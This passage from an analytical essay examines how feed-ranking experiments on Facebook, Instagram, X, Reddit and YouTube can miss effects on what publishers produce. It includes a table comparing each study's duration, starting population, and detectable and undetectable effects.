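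A serious weakness of Clementson's argument is that any number of null results from experiments on individuals would be consistent with it, because such experiments will find little if ranking changes the supply of content for everyone. The argument therefore needs positive evidence, such as a change in what publishers produce that begins when the ranking changes and is largest among those who depend most on the platform. A company could provide this evidence fairly easily by introducing a new ranking in some countries before others, since publishers in the remaining countries would serve as the comparison.

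The same mechanism could also improve what gets published. Stray and colleagues expect that if widely used rankings favoured constructive posts, politicians and journalists would write more of them, and the effect on polarisation would be larger than in their trial. They could not test this because 9,386 volunteers were too few to give politicians a reason to change what they wrote.

The editor of a local newspaper with two reporters will notice if its comparison of council candidates reaches 300 people and a short item about a quarrel over the swimming pool reaches 20,000. At the next election she may not assign anyone to the comparison. A reader who switches to a chronological feed that year, or an auditor who compares the feed with all eligible posts, will find no sign that anything is missing, because nobody wrote the article.

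How long an experiment lasts, where its participants start and whether authors have time to respond together determine what it can find:

| Design | Duration | Starting condition | Can detect | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, ranking switched off (Guess and colleagues) | 3 months | Existing users of the ranked feed | Effects of leaving the ranked feed | Effects that ranking had before the study and that persist; changes in supply |
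| X, ranking switched on (Gauthier and colleagues) | 7 weeks | People who had chosen the chronological feed | Early effects of ranking, including new follows | Whether typical users would react the same way; effects over years; changes in supply |
| X, ranking switched off (Gauthier and colleagues) | 7 weeks | People on the default ranked feed | Effects that fade quickly once ranking stops | Effects that persist through the accounts people follow; changes in supply |
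| X, polarising posts moved (Piccardi and colleagues) | 1 week after 3 days' baseline | X users with political feeds, before an election | The effect of one kind of post on feelings | Whether the effect lasts; effects on people with little politics in their feeds; changes in supply |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, five new rankings (Stray and colleagues) | 6 months | Desktop users with established accounts | Small effects that build up over months | Effects of feeds on phones; how friends and authors would respond if everyone had the new ranking |
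| Imitation of YouTube (Liu and colleagues) | One session, 23 minutes on average | Americans with views on two policy issues | Immediate persuasion by a slanted choice of videos | Effects of months of viewing; rare effects on vulnerable people; changes in supply |
| Before-and-after study of a platform-wide change | Months or years | Everyone on the platform, including publishers | Changes in what publishers and politicians produce | Whether the ranking or some other event at the time was the cause |
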